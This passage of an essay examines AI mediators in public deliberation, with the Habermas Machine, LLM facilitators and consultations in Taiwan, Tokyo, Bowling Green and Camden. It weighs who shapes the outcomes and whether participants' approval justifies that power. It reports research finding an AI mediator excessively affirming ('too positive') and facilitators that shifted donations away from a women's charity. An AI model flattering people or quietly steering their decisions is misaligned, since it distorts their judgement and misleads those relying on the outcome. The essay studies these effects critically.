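Choices about training data could unintentionally produce uneven accuracy. In the 2022 study, participants rated every statement twice, and Bakker and colleagues dropped those whose two sets of ratings did not match well enough, keeping 1,028 of the 1,524 people who supplied training data. They also ignored pairs of statements that a person had rated within one point of each other. Both steps are sensible ways to remove noise, but undecided people probably rate less consistently, and people with mild preferences give fewer ratings that are far apart. The reward model may therefore have learned least about these people.

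A designer can compensate for some errors in the predicted rankings by changing the aggregation rule. Instead of using one predicted ranking for each person, the system could use a range of possible rankings, weighted by how likely each is. Tessler and colleagues recommend exploring such methods but say they would not fully remove a bias in the predictions. If the model predicted the wrong ranking for someone with great confidence, that ranking would still receive full weight.

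### Opinions and decisions

A different text does not necessarily lead people to different opinions. In the 2024 experiments by Tessler and colleagues, opinions also converged in rounds in which the human mediator's statement won. No published experiment seems to have given comparable groups differently designed versions of a statement-writing mediator and then compared their opinions on the issue.

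*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) comes somewhat closer. It compared an AI system with human mediators in the private conversations that prepare people for a negotiation. About 37 per cent of the AI's messages contained something affirming, against 19 per cent of the human mediators', and users often complained that the AI was "too positive". People who had talked to the AI then rated the issues in dispute as slightly more important than before, by 0.20 points on average, while those who had talked to a human mediator rated them as less important, by 0.36 points.

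Someone who comes to care more about every issue has less room to trade one for another, so the difference could affect a negotiation. The researchers suspected that the AI's constant affirmation caused it, and rewrote the prompts to make the AI challenge people more. The first comparison cannot confirm this, because an AI and a human mediator differ in many other ways. It also measured how much people cared about an issue, which may change even if their position does not.

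The best evidence on decisions comes from Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, put participants in groups of three, with $7,200 in real donations at stake. In each of three rounds, participants divided a budget among three charities on their own, discussed it with their group for five minutes by text chat, and then divided it again. An AI facilitator took part in most of the discussions but, unlike the Habermas Machine, did not write a group statement.

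Parisi and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, 204 people used three models with the same short prompt. In the second, 675 people used one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, under two prompts, and had a round with no facilitator. One prompt asked the facilitator to summarize the discussion, and the other asked it to step in when it detected certain problems, such as people agreeing without giving reasons.

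Neither experiment found a significant effect on how much the group agreed, but the median agreement score after the first round was already 91 out of 100, which left little room for one. The budget split did change. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget after discussions with the problem-spotting facilitator than after discussions with no facilitator, and 3.8 points less after discussions with the summarising facilitator. Participants generally preferred having a facilitator, so asking them whether they liked the process would not have revealed this shift.

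The facilitators moved money away from a women's charity, though nobody had intended this. After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues think it happened because the facilitators repeated and formalised the splits that participants proposed, including extreme ones. If someone suggests giving a charity 5 per cent and the facilitator writes that figure into a summary, the others may start to bargain from it. The largest shifts tended to involve charities where people's allocations varied most, which fits this explanation.

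The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the finding needs some caution. Nine charities and two facilitators gave 18 comparisons, about one of which would look significant at the 5 per cent level by chance. The result for the Global Fund for Women is much stronger (P < 0.001). But the analysis compared allocations after the discussion without subtracting what people had favoured beforehand. Group members also influence one another, so if the test treated them as independent, the result is less certain than the P value suggests.

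Even taken at face value, the 5.5 points measure the effect of adding a facilitator. The effect of changing its prompt is the difference between 5.5 and 3.8, or 1.7 points, and Parisi and colleagues did not test whether that difference could be due to chance. Since both prompts moved money in the same direction, the shift may come from something they had in common, such as the model or the restating of proposals.

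The mediator's behavior depends on the model as well as the prompt. With identical instructions, Claude 4.5 Haiku wrote an average of 226 words per discussion, Gemini 539 and GPT-5 mini 579. The three people in the chat together wrote 100 to 122 words. Groups with Gemini gave more to an animal welfare charity than groups with no facilitator. However, the first experiment had no rounds without a facilitator, so this comparison relies on people from the second experiment and is not randomized.

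A direct test of a designer's influence would randomly assign many groups to one of two mediators that differ in a single respect, such as the prompt, the aggregation rule or whether a compromise draft is available. Researchers would compare the groups' statements, then people's opinions some time later, and then a decision with something at stake. A simple comparison needs nearly 1,600 people per mediator to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 55 per cent support for a policy. It needs more if people in the same group influence one another, and fewer if the analysis also uses each person's opinion from before the discussion. Detecting a ten-point difference would take about 400 people per mediator, whereas DeepMind's virtual citizens' assembly had 200 people and one mediator.

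## Who made the design decisions in real consultations?

One research team made nearly all the design decisions in the Habermas Machine experiments. Ministries, councils, volunteers, consultants and software companies share those decisions in public consultations, and it can be hard to find out afterwards who made which. The four consultations below took place between 2015 and 2026. The first involved no language model, which makes it a useful comparison for the others.

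### Taiwan: vTaiwan and Uber, 2015

vTaiwan is a consultation process that combines online and face-to-face discussion. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* traces it to the Sunflower Movement, the mass protests of 2014, after which the government asked g0v, a community of volunteer programmers, for a way to listen to people across the country. The process relied on everyone with a stake in an issue turning up and agreeing on a working group, so that nobody in parliament or the media could dismiss the result. Audrey Tang, a g0v programmer who later became Taiwan's digital minister, says this did not work for Uber. In the summer of 2015, according to Shareable's *Open-data Hactivists Help Taipei Craft Regulatory Response to Uber*, g0v ran a four-week public survey on Polis.

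The organisers of vTaiwan's UberX consultation asked whether UberX, a service in which people carried passengers in private cars, should have to follow the same laws as taxis and car rental companies. Moats and Tseng, in *Sorting a Public?*, point out that this question invites a yes or a no, which may have made two opposing camps more likely. They suggest that the organisers could have asked how the government should regulate Uber, if at all. On the consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客*, the organisers also told participants to begin with "I feel", keep to one opinion per statement, and avoid asking questions or replying to others.

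Moats and Tseng obtained daily records of the consultation with the help of a data scientist from the company behind Polis. Their published list of statements shows which account posted each one and whether it stayed up. An unnamed moderator entered the first ten on 30 June, two weeks before official voting began. Three of these were about the voters themselves, such as "I am a Taxi driver". Most of the others were proposals, for example that Uber should pay tax where it operates or that its drivers should have insurance. On the first day of official voting, the moderator's account added four more statements, all critical of Uber, within 18 seconds, which suggests that somebody had prepared them. Moats and Tseng think the moderator's sample opinions may have come from the organisers or from earlier discussions.

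The moderator's account entered 46 of the 145 statements on the list, and 44 of these stayed up. Participants entered the other 99, and 63 of those appear to have been deleted. More than half of the 80 surviving statements were therefore in the moderator's words. The list seems incomplete, since Moats and Tseng put the total at 196 elsewhere in the article, so the proportions for the whole conversation may differ.

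Many of the moderator's entries shortened participants' statements, so the ideas often still came from the public. But rewording a statement can remove part of its argument. One participant wrote that taxi drivers in Taipei already faced fierce competition from the metro, buses and shared bikes, and asked people to think twice about making their lives harder. Five minutes later the moderator posted a statement that kept only the claim that Uber would make it hard for taxi drivers to survive.

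In another case, the moderator's rewording seems to have added a claim. On 16 July several participants complained that Uber was still operating although the government had ordered it to stop. The moderator deleted their comments, possibly because they were too long, and posted a statement that the government should try to suspend Uber's business and that citizens did not have to give opinions on the matter. Moats and Tseng think this was probably a condensed version of the deleted complaints. The statement ended up with more votes against it than any other in the consultation. But in Moats and Tseng's translation, none of the complaints included the point about citizens' opinions, so some voters may have been rejecting the moderator's addition and not the original complaint.

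The makers of Polis set the rules for sorting participants into groups. The software found four opinion groups on 15 July, three the next day and two by 17 July. Moats and Tseng suspect that showing people two distinct groups hardened the division, although many members of each group voted for statements popular with the other. The split into two groups came slightly before the comments turned into a contest between praise and criticism of Uber, but Moats and Tseng say it is impossible to know which caused the other.

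Participants could still put a new idea on the agenda. One of the most popular statements, which a participant wrote, asked the government to make the taxi industry improve its management so that drivers and passengers would enjoy the same quality as with Uber. It had 95 per cent support across all groups, according to extracts that the programmer Hirokazu Nishio collected in *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*

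The organisers then held a face-to-face meeting on 27 August. Participants included transport academics who had studied taxis, according to the transcript on SayIt (2015), a site that publishes records of such meetings. Tang later summarised the consensus as three conditions, which were that Uber had to pay taxes, display its registration prominently and provide proof of insurance. The moderator's first ten statements had already raised tax, insurance and the marking of cars. This may mean that these seed statements set the agenda, or just that the organisers knew what people were arguing about. We cannot tell which from the records, because nobody ran the same consultation with different seed statements.

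### What the Taiwanese government did with the result

Moats and Tseng say the consultation led the transport ministry to revise several clauses in its regulations. But the dispute went on for years. At one point, Tang said that UberX had not yet kept its promises. In November 2016, a little over a year after vTaiwan consulted the public, the transport authorities said they would ask Apple and Google to remove Uber's apps from their stores (Fortune 2016). Uber responded with an open letter asking President Tsai Ing-wen to let the people decide.

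In March 2019 Uber urged the ministry to reconsider further rule changes. The Hong Kong Legislative Council Secretariat's *Regulation of ride-hailing apps in selected places* (2020) lists Taiwan among the places with special rules to keep Uber from competing directly with taxis. Tang has described a later settlement in which passengers can call ordinary taxis through the Uber app. The consultation probably influenced this outcome, but so did years of bargaining and enforcement.

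A common criticism of vTaiwan is that officials were not bound to act on its results. In the Uber consultation, the organisers promised only to ask the transport ministry for a response and then decide whether to begin another stage. PNN, the news site of a Taiwanese public broadcaster, reported that vTaiwan collects opinions and forms proposals, officials give a first reply within seven days, and the executive decides. Staff at the relevant agencies have to take part, according to the Computational Democracy Project, but they are still free to reject the conclusions.

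This freedom may have limited vTaiwan's results. In January 2020 Tang told an interviewer that the usual figure of 26 pieces of legislation had not changed, although parliament had since passed a few that had been drafts (transcript on SayIt, 2020). A discussion about e-scooters had produced an agreement among stakeholders but no regulation yet. Tang also mentioned a draft law that would give processes like vTaiwan constant state support.

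Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of Digital Participation* gives a different reason for vTaiwan's decline: the drawbacks of its complexity and focus on technology began to show, while alternatives such as Join, the government's petition platform, became more popular. Tang has described vTaiwan as moving into a "lab-like" role while Join became an established institution.

### Tokyo: from a campaign tool to a government tool

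In June 2024 Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, entrepreneur and author, announced that he was running for governor of Tokyo. Candidates usually spend a campaign broadcasting their own views. Anno wanted to use technology to hear voters' opinions as well, which he called "broad listening", according to the announcement reproduced in Nishio (2024), *Takahiro Yasuno to run for Governor of Tokyo*. ("Yasuno" is a mistranslation of Anno's name.)

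Anno's campaign used Talk to the City, which lets a report's creator change its prompts and settings. Nishio says in *Diary 2024-07-08* that he and Anno's team made a Japanese patch and a preview system for broad listening. The team was therefore an operator that also did some of the designer's work. It was the convener too, since the consultation was about Anno's own manifesto.

The campaign used AI for more than sorting opinions. In a transcript on SayIt, Tang says people could telephone a copy of Anno's voice, and his avatar broadcast updates on YouTube around the clock. The campaign also used AI to hide libellous comments on GitHub, according to a post that Nishio reproduces. Software therefore made at least some of the moderation decisions under rules that the campaign controlled, whereas a person removed comments in Taiwan. A filter for libel could also hide harsh but legitimate criticism,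 and only a list of the hidden comments would show whether it did.

The post came from someone at Liquitous, a company that already supplied similar technology to Japanese municipalities. The writer sympathised with some of Anno's arguments but wondered whether more efficient technology could, or should, save time in the democratic process itself. People may still need weeks to think about one another's views, even if a tool can sort ten thousand of their comments in minutes.

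Anno finished fifth. Tang says Anno's platform came first for usefulness in an independent ranking, ahead of that of the winner, Yuriko Koike. Neither result shows how much the public's suggestions improved the manifesto, because there is no version without them to compare it with.

Anno had promised to release all the campaign's programs as open source after the election. An index that Nishio maintains lists a code repository, published Talk to the City reports and the team's own accounts of the campaign. Outsiders can examine much more than they could with only a finished summary, but they would still need the original comments and a record of any changes to the prompts to work out why a particular topic appeared.

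After the election Koike made Anno an adviser to GovTech Tokyo, the body that supports the city's digital services. The metropolitan government then used Talk to the City in a call for opinions on what Tokyo should be like in the 2050s. *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening*, a set of project notes, lists press conferences by both Koike and Anno on 22 November 2024, along with material from two government bureaus. Anno's team had used the same kind of software to ask what should go into a candidate's manifesto. Now officials ran the consultation, chose the question and could put the answers into a government strategy.

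The Tokyo Metropolitan Government says the resulting strategy, with 296 goals, reflects a broad range of residents' opinions "with the help of AI". That could mean public comments produced new goals, or that officials found comments supporting goals they already had. To tell which happened, a reader would need the draft goals from before the consultation and a record of what changed afterwards.

Political parties have also taken up broad listening. Anno founded a party, Team Mirai, in 2025. Developers working on related civic projects built Kouchou AI, an open-source Japanese tool based on Talk to the City. Tang has said that the ruling party and the two largest opposition parties all used broad listening in 2025. A party using such a tool for its own programme can choose the question, edit the prompts and decide which suggestions to adopt, whereas a government's consultation also affects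 people who voted for somebody else.

### Bowling Green, Kentucky, 2025

Bowling Green had used Polis before its 2025 consultation. The 2018 conversation that the makers of Polis later summarised with Claude came out of a civic assembly founded by Sam Ford and three other residents. The WKU Herald's *Civic Assembly gives citizens platform to discuss improving Bowling Green* reports 225,450 votes and a public meeting of nearly 250 people. Ford later co-founded Innovation Engine, a local strategy firm that worked on almost every stage of the 2025 consultation.

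Warren County, which includes the city, convened the consultation. Its elected head, Judge-Executive Doug Gorman, wanted to plan for growth. The county has about 150,000 residents, and the local chamber of commerce expects 233,000 by 2050. In 2023 more than 40 local leaders attended a workshop, co-led by Ford, to imagine the area with twice the population. According to the BG2050 Initiative's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), the planning group later grew to around 100 people in eight "pillar" groups, on subjects such as housing, tourism and public health.

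These leaders also had early influence on the public consultation, What Could BG Be?, which ran on Polis from 14 February to 17 March 2025. The pillar groups tested the technology in late 2024, and the public website started with statements from that pilot, as Bowling Green Daily News' *BG 2050* reported. Darshana Narayanan, a founding member of the Computational Democracy Project, managed the project on the ground.

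*We Asked. You answered*, the report by the organisers of What Could BG Be?, counts 7,890 residents and 1,034,868 votes. The strategic plan gives about 4,000 unique ideas, and Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas* gives 3,940. On these figures, the average participant voted on 131 ideas, about 3 per cent of the total. The order in which Polis showed the ideas therefore mattered a great deal, and the makers of Polis had written the formula that determined it.

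About one in twenty of the county's residents took part, a large turnout for a local consultation. But the organisers stored no demographic data, which protected people's privacy but made it impossible to check whether the participants resembled the population.

Jigsaw's Sensemaker, running on Google's Gemini model, sorted the ideas and wrote parts of the report. According to Apolitical, this was Jigsaw's first large-scale use of the tool in a live public consultation. Innovation Engine produced the report, and data visualisation engineers at the firm Polygraph helped with the report's design. An asterisk marks the summaries the model wrote. The organisers warn readers to verify the conclusions before using them to make decisions.

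The report divides the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Arts and Culture is the largest topic, with 644 ideas across its subtopics, but 330 of those are about entertainment venues and activities. If these were a separate topic, Arts and Culture would have 314 ideas and drop to seventh, behind infrastructure, economic development, community identity, public safety, entertainment and the environment. The report also splits homelessness between two topics, with 21 ideas under Housing and 59 under Public Safety and Services, so a planner who read only the housing section would miss most of them.

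Neither arrangement is wrong, and a human analyst might have chosen the same one. The organisers' report says Sensemaker sorted the ideas, but it does not say who wrote the instructions or whether anyone changed the categories. It also does not identify the moderators or list the statements they removed.

Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* claims that the tool saved an average of 28 days of work and that 83 per cent of surveyed residents thought the AI-generated report would lead to a better plan. These figures come from the company that made the model. Even if they are accurate, the second measures only what residents expected, because they could not yet compare the report with the plan.

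### From the report to the plan

The organisers released the report at an event on 15 April 2025, four weeks after voting ended (Bowling Green Daily News, *BG 2050 findings revealed*, 2025). The pillar groups then reviewed the public's ideas alongside their own and wrote recommendations. Innovation Engine combined these with guidance from a steering committee, and the initiative presented nine priorities to Warren County Fiscal Court, the county's governing body, on 30 April 2026.

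The same groups of local leaders therefore supplied some of the first statements, interpreted the public's response and recommended what to do about it. They knew the area and could spend months on the details. But they also had their own ideas before the consultation, and the strategic plan presents the recommendations without separating the public's contribution from the leaders'.

Some public preferences are easy to trace in the plan. Gorman said that redeveloping the riverfront had received more than 80 per cent positive feedback, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, and the plan proposes investment there. The organisers' report lists grocery stores, sidewalks and traffic on Scottsville Road among the things residents often raised. The plan's summaries of its nine priorities don't name any of these, though some could come under broader proposals for land use and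 infrastructure. The first priority is a coordinated effort to tell the area's story. This had some basis in the consultation, where the public submitted 237 ideas on community pride and image, but one of the eight pillar groups was also devoted to storytelling.

The choice of nine priorities probably affected the plan more than any single sentence Gemini wrote. People made that choice over about a year and had access to the original ideas. The Fiscal Court and other local bodies still have to decide what to fund.

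Jigsaw and the Napolitan Institute, a polling organisation, later used the Bowling Green consultation as the model for a national project called We the People, according to WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, ‘We the People’ project*. PBS's *What Could BG Be Goes Nationwide* describes a group of around 2,500 Americans from every congressional district, whom the organisers say they chose at random. Jigsaw, which made the summarising tool, was also one of the conveners of the national project, whereas a county government had called the Bowling Green consultation and planned to use the result.

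### Camden, 2025 to 2026

Waves is a €1 million trial of digital democracy run by the British think tank Demos with several partners, according to Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*. It alternates between short online exercises open to anyone in an area and longer discussions among a small panel. The London borough of Camden was the first council to try it, in a consultation on adult social care called Who Cares?

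When the consultation began, Camden Council (2025) promised to use "the power of AI" to give thousands of residents a chance to shape decisions. About 1,500 took part, and AI contributed much less to the result than the council had suggested. The details come from the council's report *Who Cares?* (2026), which is unusually open about what went wrong.

Demos chose the technology. Camden helped manage it but had no part in deciding which tools to try. The money came through a Google.org programme, but the grant did not require Google's technology and the Camden trial used none. Camden received £31,500 for delivery, not counting staff time or evaluation. The partners designed the four phases together, and New Local (2025), a think tank that helped the councils learn from the trial, also describes the design as joint.

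| Phase | Residents | What AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open question, September–October 2025 | More than 1,200 | Remesh predicted how residents would vote on one another's answers, but Camden did not use the predictions | Residents wrote 2,235 priorities |
| 2. Panel, November–December 2025 | 41 | PSi analysed discussions, and KnowMore answered questions from a fixed set of sources | Experts gave briefings, the panel discussed and voted, and people checked PSi's analysis |
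| 3. Public feedback, January–February 2026 | 564 completed responses | No use of AI described | Residents and local organisations responded to the findings so far |
| 4. Panel, February–March 2026 | 30 | No use of AI described | The panel drafted, revised and voted on the final text |

In the first phase, residents said what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care. They typed answers into Remesh, an online survey tool, and voted on a random selection of other people's answers. Remesh can use such votes to predict how people would vote on answers they haven't seen, and so identify likely consensus. Camden decided not to use these results because it had unresolved technical questions for the company. A council without staff to ask such questions might have accepted the results.

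Camden does not say whether staff, Demos or software grouped the 2,235 priorities into ten themes for the panel. These themes set the agenda for what followed. Camden names the top three as choice and control, affordability and fair funding, and quality and safety.

The Sortition Foundation then drew a representative panel of 50 from nearly 800 volunteers, and 41 took part. They used PSi, a tool that divides people into small audio discussions, has them vote on ideas and drops the ideas with the fewest votes in each round. This worked reasonably well with the ten themes. The panel then suggested 142 actions, which the organisers reduced to 71 by removing duplicates, but 71 was still too many. PSi's formula linking the number of ideas to the time available gave the panel four rounds of only ten minutes each, and participants may not have discussed every idea.

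A rule in the software therefore affected the ranking of the actions, but Camden limited the rule's influence by calling the exercise premature and saying the result lacked rigour. The council kept the 71 actions as a long list of ideas and had more confidence in the ranking of the ten themes. It also found that PSi's AI analysis was less mature than expected and needed manual checks. Residents hardly used KnowMore, a tool meant to answer their questions about social care from policy documents and other approved sources. Some said they had no time, and others did not find it useful or were not confident using it.

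In the third phase, the organisers showed residents a written summary and asked what the panel should consider next. Camden doesn't say who wrote the summary. The council's project team also consulted charities and community organisations, whose comments became questions for the panel. Such questions can be useful, but whoever writes them influences what the panel spends its time on.

For the last phase the organisers abandoned PSi and KnowMore and used only Zoom. Thirty panel members returned and wrote a set of expectations for each of five groups, from individual residents to central government. They decided that 73 per cent support would count as consensus, and the five sets received between 83 and 97 per cent. In a later survey, 93 per cent of participants said the outcome fairly reflected the discussion.

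The panel's members wrote the final text and set the threshold for approving it, which participants in the Habermas Machine experiments could not do. Staff from Camden and Demos still facilitated the sessions and supplied a format for each expectation. The findings were due to go to the council's Cabinet in July 2026, and Camden says it will review the ideas for duplication, feasibility and legal problems. The council does not have to carry out any of them, even though the residents' support was nearly unanimous.

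### Who decided what

The Japanese case in the table is Anno's 2024 campaign, because the later uses had different conveners. "Not stated" means that the organisers' accounts and the studies cited above do not identify who made the decision.

| Decision | Taiwan, 2015 | Anno campaign, 2024 | Bowling Green, 2025 | Camden, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | vTaiwan organisers | Campaign | County set the theme; wording not stated | Council led the project; wording not stated |
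| First statements | Moderator | Not stated | Pillar groups, through a pilot | None described |
| Moderation | Unnamed moderator | Campaign, partly with AI | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tool or model | Polis; no language model | Campaign adapted Talk to the City | Polis; Jigsaw supplied Sensemaker, which used Gemini | Demos chose the tools |
| Prompts | None | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
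| Summary | Organisers, from Polis results | Campaign, using Talk to the City | Gemini and Innovation Engine | Author of interim summary not stated; panel wrote final text |
| Use of the result | Transport ministry | Candidate | Pillar groups and Innovation Engine, then Fiscal Court | Council's Cabinet |

The maker of the language model had the most influence in Bowling Green, where Google's Jigsaw supplied the tool and its model, helped organise the consultation, and provided the text for parts of the report. Even there, a local firm edited the report and local leaders chose the priorities. In Camden the suppliers had little influence on the final text, because the organisers set aside or stopped using most of what the AI tools produced. A company's power over a consultation seems to depend heavily on whether the operator has the time and confidence to reject its tools' output.

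Conveners and operators had more power than the software's makers in most of the other decisions. The clearest example of control over wording comes from Taiwan, where a person, not a model, rewrote the participants' statements. Taiwan may be the clearest example partly because Moats and Tseng obtained a list of what the moderator deleted. Moderators in the other consultations could have intervened as much, or very little, without leaving a public record. In all four cases, the people who received the result were also free to decide how much of it to use.

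The largest gaps in the published accounts concern the steps between the public's comments and the finished summary. None of those for the three consultations that used AI identifies who wrote the prompts, and Camden does not say who or what grouped its 2,235 priorities into ten themes. A resident who thinks a category misrepresents what people wrote can complain to the convener, but may have no way to find out who was responsible for it.

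## Is the designer's power a problem if participants approve of the result?

The designer's power can be a problem even if participants approve of the result. Approval is good evidence that the members of a group can accept a statement, and any convener should want it. But participants judge only the texts they see. By then the designer has decided what kind of text the mediator is designed to produce, which drafts reach the group and how rankings determine the winner. Since the Habermas Machine appeared in 2024, political theorists have raised several objections to this arrangement. Some are not about the designer's power, and some apply equally to a citizens' assembly run entirely by people.

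### The norms built into the procedure

Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that DeepMind's researchers built a narrow idea of democracy into the Habermas Machine. His premise is that every algorithm simplifies what it handles, so somebody has to choose what to keep. He says the researchers judged a process by its efficiency, fairness and scalability, and assumed these standards were neutral.

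He thinks the resulting procedure overvalues agreement and confines people to private input. It also cuts deliberation into small tasks. He counts four tasks for each participant, two of writing and two of evaluating, omitting only the final choice between the first and the revised statement. He compares this to the division of labour in a factory, where managers split a job into parts so that each part costs less. The participants supply opinions and ratings, and the machine relates one person's view to another's.

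In the voting-age example, a resident who wants 16-year-olds to be able to vote cannot ask her retired neighbour why he objects. If he changes his mind, it will be because of a text written by a model, and he cannot question the model either.

Palomo Hernández also objects to how the researchers set the agenda. One of their seed questions was about horoscopes, and he would have preferred one about regulating large technology companies. Another asked about "further" increasing corporate taxes, which may suggest that those taxes have already risen a lot. He cites the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote that the members of a democratic association must have the exclusive opportunity to decide what goes on its agenda. The experiments don't meet this requirement, because the researchers chose the questions. But Palomo Hernández concedes that the question list is not really part of the machine,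 and that a group could use the machine on a question it had chosen itself.

The best reply is that there are reasons for these features. Writing in private protects people from social pressure, and confident speakers tend to dominate conversations. Tessler and colleagues report that in surveys after the 2024 experiments, participants usually said they had influenced the outcome and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Palomo Hernández also acknowledges that many of his criticisms apply to other organised forms of deliberation, though he thinks AI reproduces or worsens the faults. He worked only from what DeepMind had published, and he calls for interviews with the designers and studies of the tool in use.

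His criticism that the researchers' idea of fairness is utilitarian is partly out of date. It rests on the 2022 system, which maximised average agreement, but the 2024 system counts rankings. His stronger point concerns reflexivity, his term for the principle that people may contest anything in a democratic discussion, including its rules. Participants in the experiments could not ask for a conversation, a third round or a different voting rule. The surveys suggest that they were comfortable with the only role they were offered.

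### Is agreement the right goal?

DeepMind's researchers named the machine after Habermas because, in their words, he proposed that agreement will emerge "when rational people deliberate under idealized conditions". Several scholars think this misreads him. As Palomo Hernández explains, Habermas holds that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreeing, because otherwise they are only trying to get their way. This openness is a condition for having the discussion, but it doesn't follow that the discussion should end in agreement. In a 2022 article, Habermas called consensus "unattainable". A decision that follows a good discussion is presumed reasonable, and anybody may reopen it.

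Revel and Pénigaud (2025) make a related criticism in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*. For Habermas, they say, the force of communication comes from people giving one another reasons, and adding their statements together can't replace that. In the conference abstract *AI and Deliberation*, Bernard Reber of Sciences Po says that such tools resemble sophisticated surveys more than genuine deliberation. The moral philosopher Alessandro Volpe (2025) is more sympathetic. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, he accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but thinks that a generator of consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement, its moral inclusivity and the kind of rationality it assumes.

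A badly chosen name would do little harm by itself, but a council might give a statement more weight than it deserves. If five residents sign a text beginning "We believe", the council may assume they agreed on it after debating each other, when they never communicated.

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe objects to consensus as a goal. She argues in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism?* (1999) that conflict is a permanent part of politics and that every consensus excludes somebody. She thinks democracy should turn enemies into adversaries, who fight over policy while accepting each other's right to do so. On this view, a statement that everybody signs can be worse than an open quarrel, because it hides who lost. Henrik Skaug Sætra raises a milder version of this worry in his Communications of the ACM post. He thinks the most meaningful democratic work happens in the friction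 between people, since disagreements and emotional reactions help them understand the underlying values.

Tessler and colleagues have a good answer to much of this. Their definition of common ground does not require people to share a belief, so a statement of it can take the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". They even cite Mouffe to support pointing out legitimate differences that the group recognises. For the voting age, such a statement might be: "We agree that schools should teach more about politics. We disagree about votes at 16, mainly because some of us think people that age are too easily influenced." A council would learn more from this than from a vague endorsement of young people's participation, and nobody would have to pretend to agree.

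Revel and Pénigaud point out that changing the prompt could make the Habermas Machine look for areas of disagreement. They also describe a system with a different goal, Generative Social Choice, which produces a set of statements that represent different parts of a group. With five statements for 100 people, it is designed to give any 20 people with sufficiently similar preferences a statement that represents them.

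An AI mediator does not have to seek consensus. But the statements in the 2024 experiments took the "We believe" form, and the machine chose among drafts by predicting which ones people would prefer. A draft that spells out a disagreement might do badly because everyone finds an opponent's view in it, or it might do well because people appreciate its honesty. The experiments did not set out to test which is more likely.

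This reply weakens the objection to the goal but makes the designer's power look greater. One line in a prompt could determine whether a council reads that its residents agree or are divided, and the residents might approve of either text.

### Domination without interference

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object to power even if nobody misuses it. He asks us to imagine a slave whose kind master never gives a cruel order, but could do so at any time without the slave being able to stop him. Pettit calls this domination, and he holds that it makes the slave unfree even if the master never interferes. He counts removing or misrepresenting one of a person's options as interference, as well as using force.

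A designer could instruct the model never to propose a compromise, or to describe one side's position in unflattering terms. If the participants can neither discover this nor prevent it, they depend on the designer's goodwill. Their approval of the result doesn't answer this objection, because a slave might also be content while still depending on a master's goodwill. Nor would a perfect test for bias answer it, since the test would show only that nobody had misused the power so far.

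*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) cites Pettit in describing democratic accountability as a counter-power that balances the power of those who act on our behalf. Lazar and Manuali ask what reason someone in the minority would have to accept a language model's verdict. People who lose a majority vote can see how the count went, but when a model has produced the outcome, Lazar and Manuali say, nobody can reproduce the decision or guarantee that no outside influence affected it. Pettit suggests a test that fits this case. People who lose under a fair system can put it down to bad luck, whereas people under domination have reason to suspect that somebody's will is working against them.

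Defenders can reply that the comparison with slavery is exaggerated. Participants can leave at any time, and Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's outputs as proposals that people can criticise and reject. A designer who has published a fixed model also cannot interfere in a particular consultation and may know nothing about it. The model may still be biased, but nobody can change it at will.

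This reply seems sufficient for the experiments, because the participants were volunteers and no policy depended on what they wrote. It is less convincing for a resident whose council intends to act on the statement. She can decline to take part, but the council will still receive a text in the residents' name, and the resulting policy will apply to her. If the council uses an online commercial chatbot, the company that runs it may also update the model, and the operator can rewrite the prompt between rounds.

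The degree of domination therefore depends on whether anyone can alter the mediator during a consultation, whether the participants could find out and stop them, and how closely the decision follows the statement. By these standards, the operator and the convener will often have more power to dominate than the engineers who trained the model. The moderator in Taiwan, for example, could reword a comment within minutes. Pettit's argument is a reason to give participants some control over whoever holds such power, but it cannot show that any particular statement was unfair.

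### Corporate interest and depoliticisation

Palomo Hernández suggests that publishing research on a socially useful mediator serves as marketing for Google, which owns DeepMind, because a public that sees less risk in AI will demand less regulation of it. In *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025) say that large technology companies seem interested in such products as a way to "citizenwash" their pursuit of profit. They also expect consultancies that sell citizens' assemblies to governments to adopt AI because it makes their work easier.

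Neither article presents evidence that commercial interest changed the machine's design or the wording of any statement. A company's interest is a reason for closer scrutiny, especially when the question affects the company. If a council used a Google model to summarise residents' views on a proposed Google data centre, the conflict of interest would be obvious. It is much harder to see what Google would gain from a slanted statement on the voting age. Oleart and Palomo Hernández also report that the machine's designers say they do not intend to use it publicly.

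Their other charge, depoliticisation, does not depend on who built the machine. They argue that citizens' assemblies already separate people from the parties, unions and movements through which they can exercise power together. An AI mediator, they say, goes further because participants no longer talk to one another. They call the result "deliberation without citizens" and would rather strengthen organisations that can represent existing conflicts in public.

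They base part of this on two European Union citizens' panels in 2023. For the panel on virtual worlds, the organisers gave participants goggles so that they could meet as avatars in a virtual European Commission, but the participants worked almost entirely by video call. Their recommendations were very friendly to business. For the panel on studying and training abroad, the organisers used an image generator to make portraits of imaginary people whom the policy might help. Several of the portraits showed women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panels.

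These cases show technology distracting organisers from the question of who takes part. But political organisations could use a mediator rather than be replaced by one. A union, for example, could use one to find out what its members want before it negotiates with an employer. Tessler and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that rival parties could negotiate the wording of legislation through a mediator if they all agreed to this first. Unions and parties also have leaders who control agendas, and people who belong to no organisation may have little voice without some kind of consultation.

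Depoliticisation is mainly an objection to the convener's choice of format, and improving the mediator would not answer it. But it does affect the designer's power. A party or a union has staff who can examine a mediator and complain publicly if they find something wrong. Five strangers who log in separately have no such staff and cannot discuss the mediator with each other, so participants who come as individuals are probably the least able to notice or challenge a designer's influence.

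### What approval can prove

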